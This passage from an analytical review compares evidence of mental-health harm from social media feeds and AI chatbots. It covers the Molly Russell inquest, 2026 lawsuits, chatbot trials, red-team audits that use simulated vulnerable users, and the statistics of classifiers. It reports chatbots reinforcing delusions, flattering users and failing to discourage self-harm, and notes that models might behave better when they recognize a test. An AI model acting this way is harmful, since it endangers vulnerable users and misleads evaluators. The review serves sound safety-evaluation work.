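Johannes and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter, then estimate how many people experience an effect at least that large. If individual effects average zero and have a spread of 0.05 SD, only about 1 person in 30,000 loses 0.2 SD or more. If the spread is 0.2 SD, about 1 person in 6 does. An evaluator needs to know the spread because the mean is zero in both cases.

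There is some evidence that susceptibility depends more on the person than on the activity. *Social Media Use and Adolescents’ Well-Being* (2024) analyzed each of 387 adolescents separately, using about 90 answers per person over three weeks. Private messaging and public scrolling very rarely had different effects on the same adolescent.

None of these studies can establish or rule out severe harm, because they measured ordinary daily feelings in at most a few hundred participants.

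### An inquest and the 2026 trials

Courts and coroners examine the kind of case that surveys miss. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, died in November 2017. *Online posts viewed by Molly Russell were not safe for a child* (Payne, 2022) reports the evidence at her inquest. In her last six months, she saved, liked or shared 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100 (about one in eight) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest also sent her emails recommending posts about depression.

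The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that the platforms' algorithms had led to "binge periods" of such material, some of which she had not asked for. He concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He thought the material had probably contributed to her death in a "more than minimal way". Two weeks later, he sent a report on preventing future deaths, *Molly Russell* (Walker, 2022), to the government, Pinterest, Meta, Snap and Twitter.

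This is a finding of tail harm from feeds, and it resembles many of the chatbot cases. A young person who was already ill showed an interest in dark material, and automated systems supplied more of it. The wording requires only a fairly small contribution, since a contribution can be more than minimal even if she would have died without it. But Walker heard from company executives and had a record of what the young person had viewed, and few news reports of deaths linked to chatbots have as much evidence. Pinterest's executive agreed that the site had not been safe, while Meta's said she believed the posts that the family objected to were safe.

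In the United States, thousands of claims against social media companies began to reach trial in 2026. The table combines accounts from two Straits Times articles, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) and *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* (2026), and from *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

| Plaintiff | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| KGM, a 20-year-old woman | A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March and awarded $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled. |
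| RKC | Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled. RKC withdrew the claims against Meta. |
| SJ and KDB, aged 16 and 18 | All four companies settled by early November. |
| A Kentucky school district | The four companies settled for a combined $27 million. |
| New Mexico | The state won judgments totaling $942 million against Meta. |
| Nearly all states and territories | Meta settled for up to about $18 billion and agreed to change its apps for teenagers. |

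Only the first case produced a verdict on whether platforms had injured a particular user. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that KGM began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and later developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Meta and Google pointed to records of abuse at home and said that her therapist had never noted social media as a factor.

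The jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether it was the only cause. Her lawyers also targeted the apps' whole design, including endless scrolling, notifications, autoplay and beauty filters, partly because US law protects companies from liability for what users post. The verdict therefore doesn't isolate the ranking algorithm's role. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

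The settlements are much weaker evidence. A company may settle to avoid legal costs or to keep its executives off the witness stand, and people close to Meta told the news agency AFP that the company had settled with KDB for business reasons. The New Mexico jury case concerned whether Meta misled people about safety and whether it protected children from predators, so it has little bearing on ranking.

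More than 3,000 other claims from young people and their families are pending against the four companies, alleging injuries that range from distress to death. That is far more cases than in the collections of chatbot reports, although feeds have had more users for longer. Like those collections, this count does not measure the rate of harm, because the claimants chose to sue and most courts have not yet examined their evidence.

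The nature of the injury is also disputed. Meta argues that social media addiction can't be the basis of a claim because the standard manuals of psychiatric diagnosis don't list it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026). AI psychosis isn't a formal diagnosis either. People may still be ill, but researchers can't look up either condition by its code in hospital records, because neither has one.

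### Average effects of chatbots

Randomized trials of chatbots are fewer and smaller than those of feeds. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran together. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person used one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and had one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic they liked), which made nine groups.

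The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain both.

The trial can compare one version of ChatGPT with another. The paper reports that people using the neutral voice ended up 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a 1-to-4 scale (about 0.05 SD, p = 0.005). People using the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence, on a 1-to-5 scale.

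The reported p-value for loneliness looks too small. With about 327 users per version, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.03 points, even after adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. A difference of 0.04 would then have a p-value of about 0.16. The analysis may have treated repeated answers from one person as answers from different people. Li and colleagues later described the randomized conditions as having no significant effect, which is the safer reading.

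The trial did not randomize how much people used ChatGPT, but heavier users tended to be lonelier with all three versions. Heavier users also socialized less and were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end. People who had used companion apps before also tended to become more dependent.

Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. After the first week, the mean dependence score was 1.45, close to the minimum of 1. The trial may provide some evidence about brief daily use by adults, but it provides hardly any about someone who talks to a chatbot all night.

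Zhao and colleagues' trial, in which people gave up AI assistants, comes closer to measuring the effect of having a chatbot at all. The estimated fall in loneliness was uncertain, but somewhat larger than the improvement in emotional state from leaving Facebook or Instagram. These are different outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots are worse. But if the estimate is right, chatbots cause an average shift about as large as the one people usually associate with feeds.

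Sycophancy might also change ordinary users' beliefs a little. Someone whose chatbot keeps agreeing with them may become slightly more confident that a colleague is incompetent or that a diet works. These changes would not count as delusions, so a search for psychosis would miss them.

In the sample of Claude conversations, moderate potential for distorting beliefs was more common than severe potential. We would expect this if small effects were widespread, but a transcript can't show how much a user's confidence changed. A better test would randomly assign people to a more or less agreeable version of the same chatbot. Weeks later, researchers would ask participants how sure they were of the opinions they had discussed with it.

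### Companion users who fare differently

Surveys of companion app users have found a similar mix of good and bad outcomes to the adolescent diary studies. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. Overall, people who used the app more intensely reported higher well-being. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, heavier use was associated with lower well-being, especially if they used the app mainly for company.

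A researcher looking only at the average would have concluded that heavy use was good for people. But the difference between the groups doesn't show that the app harmed anyone, because among people with few friends, those who feel worst may use it most. The Stanford article describes the pattern as a correlation in one place, but in another it describes people as feeling lonelier "after" seeking support. A single survey can't establish that order.

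The survey also shows that the groups are hard to tell apart by asking users. Just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, yet about half described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner. More than 80% of the donated chats involved seeking emotional or social support. Donors may have had more personal conversations than other users, or fewer, if embarrassment kept some people from donating.

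In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. How much people used the chatbots did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood), social network size and problematic use were better predictors. The researchers sorted users into seven profiles, including one group of users who had gained social confidence and another at risk of becoming more isolated.

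The seven profiles don't show that people fall into seven natural types. A clustering program will divide almost any sample into groups, and another sample might give five or nine. Johannes and colleagues' objection to the diary studies also applies here. People differ, but finding out whether the chatbot affected them differently takes repeated measurements or an experiment.

### Different systems or different methods

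One explanation for the contrast is that only a chatbot can respond to a user's doubts about a false belief. A feed can show someone a video about secret surveillance, but it can't discuss whether the neighbors are involved. This difference helps explain why delusions are so prominent in the chatbot cases.

This explanation accounts less well for the rest of the evidence. Molly Russell's feeds also adapted to her, without any conversation. Long conversations give no reason to think that chatbots leave the average user unaffected, and the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that chatbots may affect the average user too.

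The other explanation is that researchers have studied the two systems with different methods. Meta opened its platforms to academics for very large experiments, which produced precise averages. Chatbots are newer, and the first evidence of harm from a new product is usually individual cases. This explains why the results look more alike when the methods are alike. Trials of both systems have found small average changes, and surveys and diaries of both have found some people who seem to do better and others who seem to do worse. Both have also led to lawsuits over severe injuries.

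The claims over feeds mostly describe depression, anxiety, eating disorders and compulsive use, while delusions are central to many chatbot reports. Part of this difference comes from where people looked, but method doesn't obviously explain all of it. The Vanderbilt researchers kept only patients with psychotic disorders, and a support group for people with AI delusions will mostly hear about delusions. But the Danish researchers searched for any kind of harm, and delusions were still the largest category they found.

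Chatbots are probably better than feeds at sustaining a delusion, but much of the remaining contrast seems to come from how each has been studied. This doesn't show that chatbots severely harm a larger share of their users, because nobody has a comparable rate for feeds.

The two explanations predict different results if researchers apply the same method to both systems.

| Study | If the systems spread harm differently | If the contrast comes from method |
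|---|---|---|
| Search the same psychiatric notes for harm linked to chatbots and to feeds | More severe cases per chatbot user than per feed user | Similar rates, perhaps with different symptoms |
| Run a chatbot trial as large as the Facebook one, with a group that uses no chatbot | Almost no change in average mood or loneliness | Small average changes, like those for feeds |
| Count severe declines among people randomly kept off a ranked feed | About as many as among people who have the feed | Fewer than among people who have the feed |

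The search of psychiatric notes would be the cheapest. Researchers could repeat the Danish search with the names of social media apps added and have the same assessors judge every note. They would also have to survey patients about which products they use, because otherwise the more popular product would seem more dangerous. Many patients use both chatbots and social media, and a psychiatrist who has read about AI psychosis may ask about ChatGPT but not TikTok, so clinicians would need to ask every patient the same questions about both.

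Counting severe declines requires far more people than academics can usually recruit, but Meta could do it. Bak-Coleman noted in 2021 that the company routinely runs randomized experiments on millions of users to learn what holds their attention, and asked whether it had ever run one on harm to vulnerable people. Such an experiment would have to record hospital admissions or large individual declines in mood.

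## Testing for both kinds of harm before release

Before release, a chatbot has no users whose health researchers could follow, so testers talk to it and judge its replies. This works fairly well for detecting severe harm to a few users, because a reply that helps someone plan a suicide is bad whether or not anyone acts on it. It is a poor way to detect small average harm, because a small change in the mood of a million people doesn't show up in any single reply or post.

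### Simulating a vulnerable user

The tester first gives an imaginary user a mental health condition and an aim for the conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan, to create 30 imaginary users.

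A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then played the user. The researchers gave it one profile at a time and told it to steer the conversation toward a safety failure without openly asking for instructions for self-harm or violence. It talked to each of nine chatbots for up to ten turns (a turn is one message and one reply) and stopped early if it judged that the chatbot had failed. Chatbots can answer the same message differently, so the researchers ran every pairing of profile and chatbot three times, for 30 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations.

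Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, such as confirming a false belief or encouraging dependence. For overall concerning behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02, and xAI's Grok 4 had the worst. Because Anthropic had made the simulated user, the grader and the best-scoring chatbot, the researchers repeated Sonnet's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both simulated user and grader. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9, still better than the 3.02 of GPT-5, the next-best chatbot. But GPT-5's score came from the original audit, and a different simulated user and grader might have changed it too.

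The last step is to hold similar conversations with a user who isn't vulnerable, such as the healthy adult in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, who had the same six aims. Without this comparison, a tester can't tell a danger to vulnerable users from a fault that affects everyone. But a healthy adult says different things, which may give the chatbot fewer chances to go wrong. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) more closely matches the conversations it compares, with distress growing in the same way with and without a delusion. Across all the models, a delusion made a safety intervention more likely while distress was mild, but in the smaller open-source models it almost stopped interventions.

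### Starting from real cases

Invented profiles may not resemble the people who come to harm. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) therefore started from 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 rewrote each case for users of different ages, sexes and incomes, which produced 2,160 scenarios. It then wrote the user's messages for each scenario, with symptoms that worsened in stages. Four models answered them, for a total of 157,054 turns.

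GPT-5-mini rated 37% of the replies as making the situation worse. This number is hard to interpret for two reasons. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the user deteriorated however well the chatbot answered. The grader also had access to the harmful outcome that each scenario was based on, but not to the earlier conversation. Information about an outcome such as a death may lead a grader to rate an ordinary reply harshly.

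Comparisons within the study are more informative, because it used the same script and grader for every model. GPT-5 did best, and Euryale, a model people often use for role play, did worst. GPT-5 made things worse in 21% of replies at the earliest stage of illness but only 10% at the third stage. A test limited to obvious emergencies would have missed much of that problem.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real users' words instead. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, involving 18 people, from the chat logs of people who had reported delusional spirals. They then asked newer models to write the chatbot's next reply at each point. Every model showed some of the harmful behaviors. Because the test returned to the original transcript after each reply, it also can't show whether a better answer would have changed what the user wrote next.

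### Grading the replies

Clinicians often disagree about how to rate a chatbot's reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate exchanges from their audit. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange had a correlation of only 0.41, while a clinician's and the grading model's had a correlation of 0.49. The model was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but neither was very reliable on a single reply. Averages over hundreds of replies are more reliable, unless the grader keeps making the same mistake.

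In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis and 79 control messages of similar length and style. In August 2025, they sent each message once to three versions of ChatGPT and received 474 replies. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it.

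For the free version, the odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for controls. *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) treats this as a ratio of probabilities, as does the researchers' own summary. That can't be right in general, because if 10% of control replies were less than fully appropriate, 26 times as many would be 260%. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by 26 gives 26 to 9, or about 74%, so in this example such replies would be about seven times as common for psychotic messages.

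Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 43 instead of 26. Both figures come from the same experiment. Analyzing the three versions together gives 26 (95% confidence interval 12 to 54), and analyzing the free version alone gives 43 (18 to 113). The intervals are wide, so the study shows a large difference but doesn't establish how large.

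### Longer conversations

Shen and colleagues tested only the first reply. Conversations in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues used averaged 82 messages, or about 41 turns, so even tests of 10 or 20 turns are short by comparison.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, varied the length of the conversation. In a 116-turn exchange with GPT-5, one researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually became convinced that reality was a computer simulation. The researchers then gave five other models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a test message. In these messages, Lee proposed to stop taking psychiatric medication, for example, or planned to cut himself off from his family. Human raters scored 195 of the 200 replies.

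GPT-4o's average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the history grew, for example by questioning the delusion or suggesting outside help. Testing only without history would have underestimated the risk from GPT-4o and overestimated it for these two models.

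The study used only one story and, with few exceptions, one reply for each combination of model, history and message. Each model also had to continue a conversation that GPT-5 had helped create. A conversation with a model that challenged Lee at turn 5 might never have reached turn 116.

Moore and colleagues found a similar effect with real conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. But sycophancy showed no clear change with longer histories once the researchers allowed for the chatbot's earlier behavior in the conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) adds that a conversation can show someone becoming psychotic even if each reply looks harmless, and measures how models respond from one simulated day to the next.

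### Apps and the models beneath them

Many tests send messages through an API, which lets software use a model without the app. The app may add hidden instructions, safety filters and a memory of earlier conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked how much the difference matters by running 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of two ChatGPT versions, both in the app and through the API.

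ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. An API test can therefore make a product look either more or less dangerous than it is. When one API model was tested again two months later, its behavior had reversed, so a published score may be out of date even if the model's name hasn't changed.

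*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRROR-Eval, a test of live products. A language model played six people, including two teenagers and an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or had begun to plan a suicide. The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with four general chatbots, the companion app Replika and three characters on Character.AI. GPT-5.4 checked each reply for harmful behavior, such as glorifying suicide or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for professional care.

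| Product | Harmful behaviors per conversation, suicidal thoughts | Harmful behaviors per conversation, suicide plan |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Product rankings depend partly on what counts as a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one flag in 47% of conversations but five or more in only 10%. Grok would have scored well on a test that only checked whether it recognized the crisis, which it did in 85% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations had five or more flags.

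Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but they didn't check GPT-5.4's grades. The test also had no healthy control user, so the results don't show how many flags the same products would receive in an ordinary conversation. The gaps between products are large enough that grading errors are unlikely to explain all of them.

### Conditions nobody tests, and models that recognize a test

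Testers can only simulate a danger they have thought of. Until October 2025, the mental health part of OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm. The company then said it would add emotional reliance and emergencies such as psychosis to the tests for future models. Newspapers had already reported cases of both. Basing tests on real cases helps, but only with harms that someone has reported.

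A model might also behave better because it recognizes the test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot identified the audit, and their clinicians rated only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and it may pick up patterns that a clinician overlooks. To check, testers could get permission to use real conversations, mix them with simulated ones on the same subject, and compare the replies.

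### What a score of 92% means

GPT-5's compliance rose from 27% to 92% on a test of conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so neither score describes ordinary use. The company also estimated how much bad replies had fallen in real conversations, and that estimate can be compared with the test result.

| Topic | Failures in the test, before and after | Reduction in the test | Estimated reduction in real use |
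|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | 80% |

The three tests correctly showed that the model had improved, but two overstated how much. This may be because testers chose hard cases by picking conversations in which a model happened to answer badly, since the same model will often do better on a second try. Moore and colleagues saw signs of this effect. Delusional behavior appeared in 86% of the original chatbot replies they selected, but in only 50% of the new replies when GPT-4o answered the same messages, although GPT-4o had written most of the originals. If OpenAI chose cases that the earlier GPT-5 had failed, the same effect could explain part of the rise to 92%.

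The score also depends on what counts as a good reply. An automated grader produced the 92%. In a separate review, clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They disagreed about roughly a quarter of replies, a much larger share than the 8% that failed the test. Some of their agreement would also happen by chance. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time.

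### From a bad reply to an injury

To get from a test score to a number of injuries, an evaluator has to multiply several quantities:

injuries = users × share at risk × chance of a bad reply × chance that a bad reply leads to injury

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, of whom 1% are at risk of severe harm during a year. A test that perfectly reproduces the conversations of those at risk finds that 5% of them would receive a seriously bad reply. Suppose also that 2% of those who receive one are injured as a result. Then 10,000 people are at risk, 500 receive a seriously bad reply and 10 are injured. The table keeps the test result the same and changes the other two assumptions.

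| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of a bad reply (from the test) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that a bad reply leads to injury | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Injuries per million users per year | 0.2 | 10 | 100 |

Even an ideal test measures only the chance of a bad reply, so the same result is compatible with one injury every five years or with 100 a year. Evaluators can look to surveys or usage data, such as OpenAI's weekly estimates, for the share of users at risk. The chance that a bad reply leads to injury is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can ethically give bad replies to suicidal people to measure how often injury follows. That estimate should include only injuries that would not have happened anyway. The calculation also leaves out injuries that good replies prevent.

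Tests are more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot. If the chance of a bad reply falls from 5% to 1%, injuries fall by 80% in all three columns, as long as the same people use the new version and its remaining bad replies are no more dangerous than before.

Evaluators must also convert a rate per reply into a rate per user. Suppose 1% of replies are bad and each user at risk receives 100 replies a year. If the bad replies are scattered at random, 63% of these users will receive at least one, but only about 5% will if the bad replies come in runs of 20. Weilnhammer and colleagues found some evidence of runs. When they replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its next five replies were also safer, by about 0.4 points on the 10-point scale.

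### Why a feed is harder to test

A clinician can recognize a dangerous chatbot reply by reading it, but no one can tell from a post about a friend's holiday that a feed has lowered average mood by 0.05 SD. Detecting that effect requires comparing people who use the feed with similar people who don't, and the effect may take weeks to appear. It also depends on what other users post and whether users' friends are on the same feed.

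Testers can examine what a feed shows to a vulnerable user, though, by creating automated accounts that pose as teenagers at risk. Each account gives its age as 13 and follows a fixed rule, such as pausing on any post about sadness or dieting and scrolling past the rest. Control accounts give the same age but pause on posts about football. The testers record every post and compare how much self-harm material the feed shows each group, and how soon.

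Suppose 20 accounts that linger on sad posts and 20 control accounts each scroll through 1,000 posts, and material about self-harm makes up 12% of posts for the first group and 1% for the controls. This would be good evidence that the feed shows more of this material to users who linger on sad posts. The sample size is 20 accounts per group, not 20,000 posts, because the posts shown to an account early on affect which posts it is shown later.

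Testers can use these accounts to look for severe harm to a few of a feed's users, but not to measure the feed's average effect. Like simulated chatbot users, the accounts show only how likely the system is to do something bad to someone at risk. An evaluator would still need to know how many teenagers behave like the accounts and how many are harmed by what they see. A program that pauses on every sad post is also more consistent than any real teenager, so it may get a more extreme feed. Records like those from the inquest into Molly Russell's death could help testers write more realistic rules.

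Platforms may detect automated accounts and treat them differently, much as a model might behave differently when it detects a test. Outsiders also can't test a new ranking until it is live, while the company can run automated accounts on an unreleased version.

### Replay, simulated users and small trials

A company can estimate some effects of a new ranking before release by using data from the current one. Suppose the current feed fills one slot at random, with an angry post 10% of the time and a calm post 90% of the time. Users who see the angry post rate their anger at 50 out of 100, and those who see the calm post rate theirs at 40, for an average of 41. The new ranking would show the angry post 30% of the time. To estimate average anger under the new ranking, the company counts each record of an angry post three times (30 ÷ 10) and each record of a calm post 0.78 times (70 ÷ 90), which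 gives 43.

Reweighting the old data fails for weeks of scrolling, because hardly anyone in those data saw the sequence of posts that the new ranking would have chosen. With ten independent slots like this one, the reweighted data give only as much information as about one-fortieth of the records would without reweighting, and with 100 slots, even a billion records would be too few. Reweighting also can't evaluate posts that the old feed never showed.

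A tester can have simulated users scroll for any length of time and measure whether a new ranking gives them more hostile posts, and whether clicking on those posts brings still more. But the simulated users' reactions come from the tester's assumptions, so any change in their "mood" is weak evidence of how the feed would affect real people.

To measure an average shift, the company has to try the new ranking on people. Detecting a change of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people per group, which is few for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Surveys inside the feed give quicker results than a survey at the end of the test, but they may pick up feelings that soon pass, like the anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X.

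Developers would need the same kind of trial to detect a small average effect of a chatbot on its users. Simulated users can't replace the human participants, because a language model playing a lonely person has no loneliness to measure.

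## Finding cases and establishing cause after release

Once a chatbot is in use, evaluators can study real vulnerable users instead of invented ones, but they have to find them among hundreds of millions of people and then work out whether the chatbot left them worse off.

### Screening live conversations

Providers screen conversations with classifiers, which are programs, often small language models, trained on labeled examples to score a conversation for signs of danger. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that automatically block replies that break its safety rules. A flag can also send the conversation to a safer model or a human reviewer.

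A classifier's sensitivity is the share of people with signs of danger whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Suppose a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens 10 million users for psychosis or mania. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% per week, 7,000 of them would show signs in a given week.

| | Signs of psychosis or mania | No signs | Total |
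|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,650 | 99,930 | 106,580 |
| Not flagged | 350 | 9,893,070 | 9,893,420 |
| Total | 7,000 | 9,993,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 1 in 16 users the classifier flags shows real signs of illness. It wrongly flags just 1% of healthy users, but most of its flags are wrong because there are over 1,400 healthy users for every ill one. Its specificity would have to reach 99.93% for half its flags to be correct.

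ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. At that scale, the same classifier would flag about 12.8 million people a week, and reviewing each case for five minutes would take about 27,000 full-time staff.

A second check that kept 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones would leave 5,985 true flags and about 5,000 false ones, so more than half would be correct. But the number of ill users missed would rise from 350 to 1,015. The second check would also do worse than this if it made the same mistakes as the first. For example, both might flag someone writing a novel about a paranoid man.

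The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. Showing a crisis line to a healthy user does little harm, but mistakenly alerting a teenager's parents or the police could do a lot. In August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations to human reviewers if a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else, and could refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

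OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers had let some dangerous content through, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. Measuring how often this happens is hard because, in the example, reviewers would have to check about 28,000 unflagged users to find one the classifier had missed.

Small errors matter even more when a company uses flags to estimate how common a problem is. The 106,580 flags are about 15 times the true number of people, so the company has to subtract the false alarms it expects. If it assumes a specificity of 99%, it gets the correct answer of 7,000 people. With the same number of flags, it would get about 1,700 if it assumed 98.95%, and about 12,300 if it assumed 99.05%. An outsider can't judge a published rate such as 0.07% without knowing the classifier's error rates and how the company measured them.

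### What the other channels miss

A classifier can screen every user, but only while they are using the app. Other channels record what happens afterward, though for far fewer people.

| Channel | What it adds | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from users and families | Changes at home, at work and in relationships | People who still believe the chatbot, and people with nobody to report for them |
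| Health records | A clinician's examination | People who never see a clinician, or whose clinician doesn't ask about chatbots |
| Incident databases | Early notice of new kinds of harm | People whose cases nobody publishes |
| Lawsuits | Sworn evidence and company documents | People without a lawyer, a provable injury or a saved conversation |
| News | Detailed accounts of individual cases | Most people who survive, recover or prefer privacy |

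The Human Line Project, the support group whose reports earlier studies used, had collected almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo. Its founder estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone looking for therapy. Of nine people interviewed separately after such episodes, more than half had first used a chatbot for practical work. These groups are small and self-selected, but the findings suggest that a provider would miss many cases if it screened only conversations that began as requests for emotional support.

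Incident databases can make weak evidence look stronger. The Danish researchers who searched psychiatric notes judged that chatbot use may have harmed 38 patients. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, cites that study as evidence that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening illness and suicides. The database labels this explanation as AI-generated. The entry also counts as one incident however many patients it covers, so the number of entries doesn't measure the number of people harmed.

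News coverage depends on what editors find interesting at the time. Chung and colleagues searched for articles published since November 2022, but all 71 they included appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Some of this clustering may have arisen because they screened only the first 100 Google News results for each search. Reported cases could therefore increase suddenly because of a famous lawsuit or the order of search results, even if the harm had not become more common.

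Researchers can sometimes estimate the total number of cases, including those missed by every channel, from the overlap between two lists. Suppose one list has 100 cases, another has 80, and 10 people appear on both. The second list includes a tenth of the people on the first. If it also includes a tenth of all cases, there are about 800 in total. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a person more likely to appear on the other. Families who sue often talk to reporters too, so comparing lawsuits with news coverage would give too low a total.

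### Why satisfaction scores can mislead

Companies also collect user ratings, but people may like replies that harm them. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites experiments in which people preferred and trusted flattering replies that made them less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. If a company chose between chatbot versions by their ratings, it would release the flattering one. Likewise, Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

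Average satisfaction ratings can hide severe harm even when the harmed users report being dissatisfied. If a chatbot severely harmed 100 of its one million users and all 100 changed their rating from satisfied to dissatisfied, the satisfaction rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. In practice, some of the 100 would be in the hospital or dead and would leave no rating.

A few weeks after someone got advice about a job or a marriage, a company could ask what they did and how it turned out. This would help because people often regret advice only after acting on it. Someone who is still deluded would probably remain satisfied, so a survey like this can't replace checks by clinicians or relatives.

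### Suicides that would have happened anyway

If a company finds that some of its users died by suicide after talking to its chatbot, it needs the base rate of suicide to know whether there were more deaths than expected. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* gives 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, the latest year it covers. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) reports an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000 for that year, down from 9.0 in 2019.

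ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026. If they died by suicide at the global rate and the chatbot had no effect on them, the expected number of deaths would be

900,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 80,000 a year

Among 1.2 billion users, there would be about 107,000 suicides a year, or 2,000 a week. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, and many would have used a search engine. If 1 in 20 of the 80,000 had mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, there would be 4,000 such conversations a year even if it had caused none of the deaths.

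The real base rate for ChatGPT users could be higher or lower, because they differ from the world's population in age, sex, country and health, and because the global figure is uncertain. According to WHO, only 86 of its 183 member states with estimates have death records good enough to use directly. Researchers use models to estimate rates in the other 97, which account for about 61% of suicides. Officials also record some suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent.

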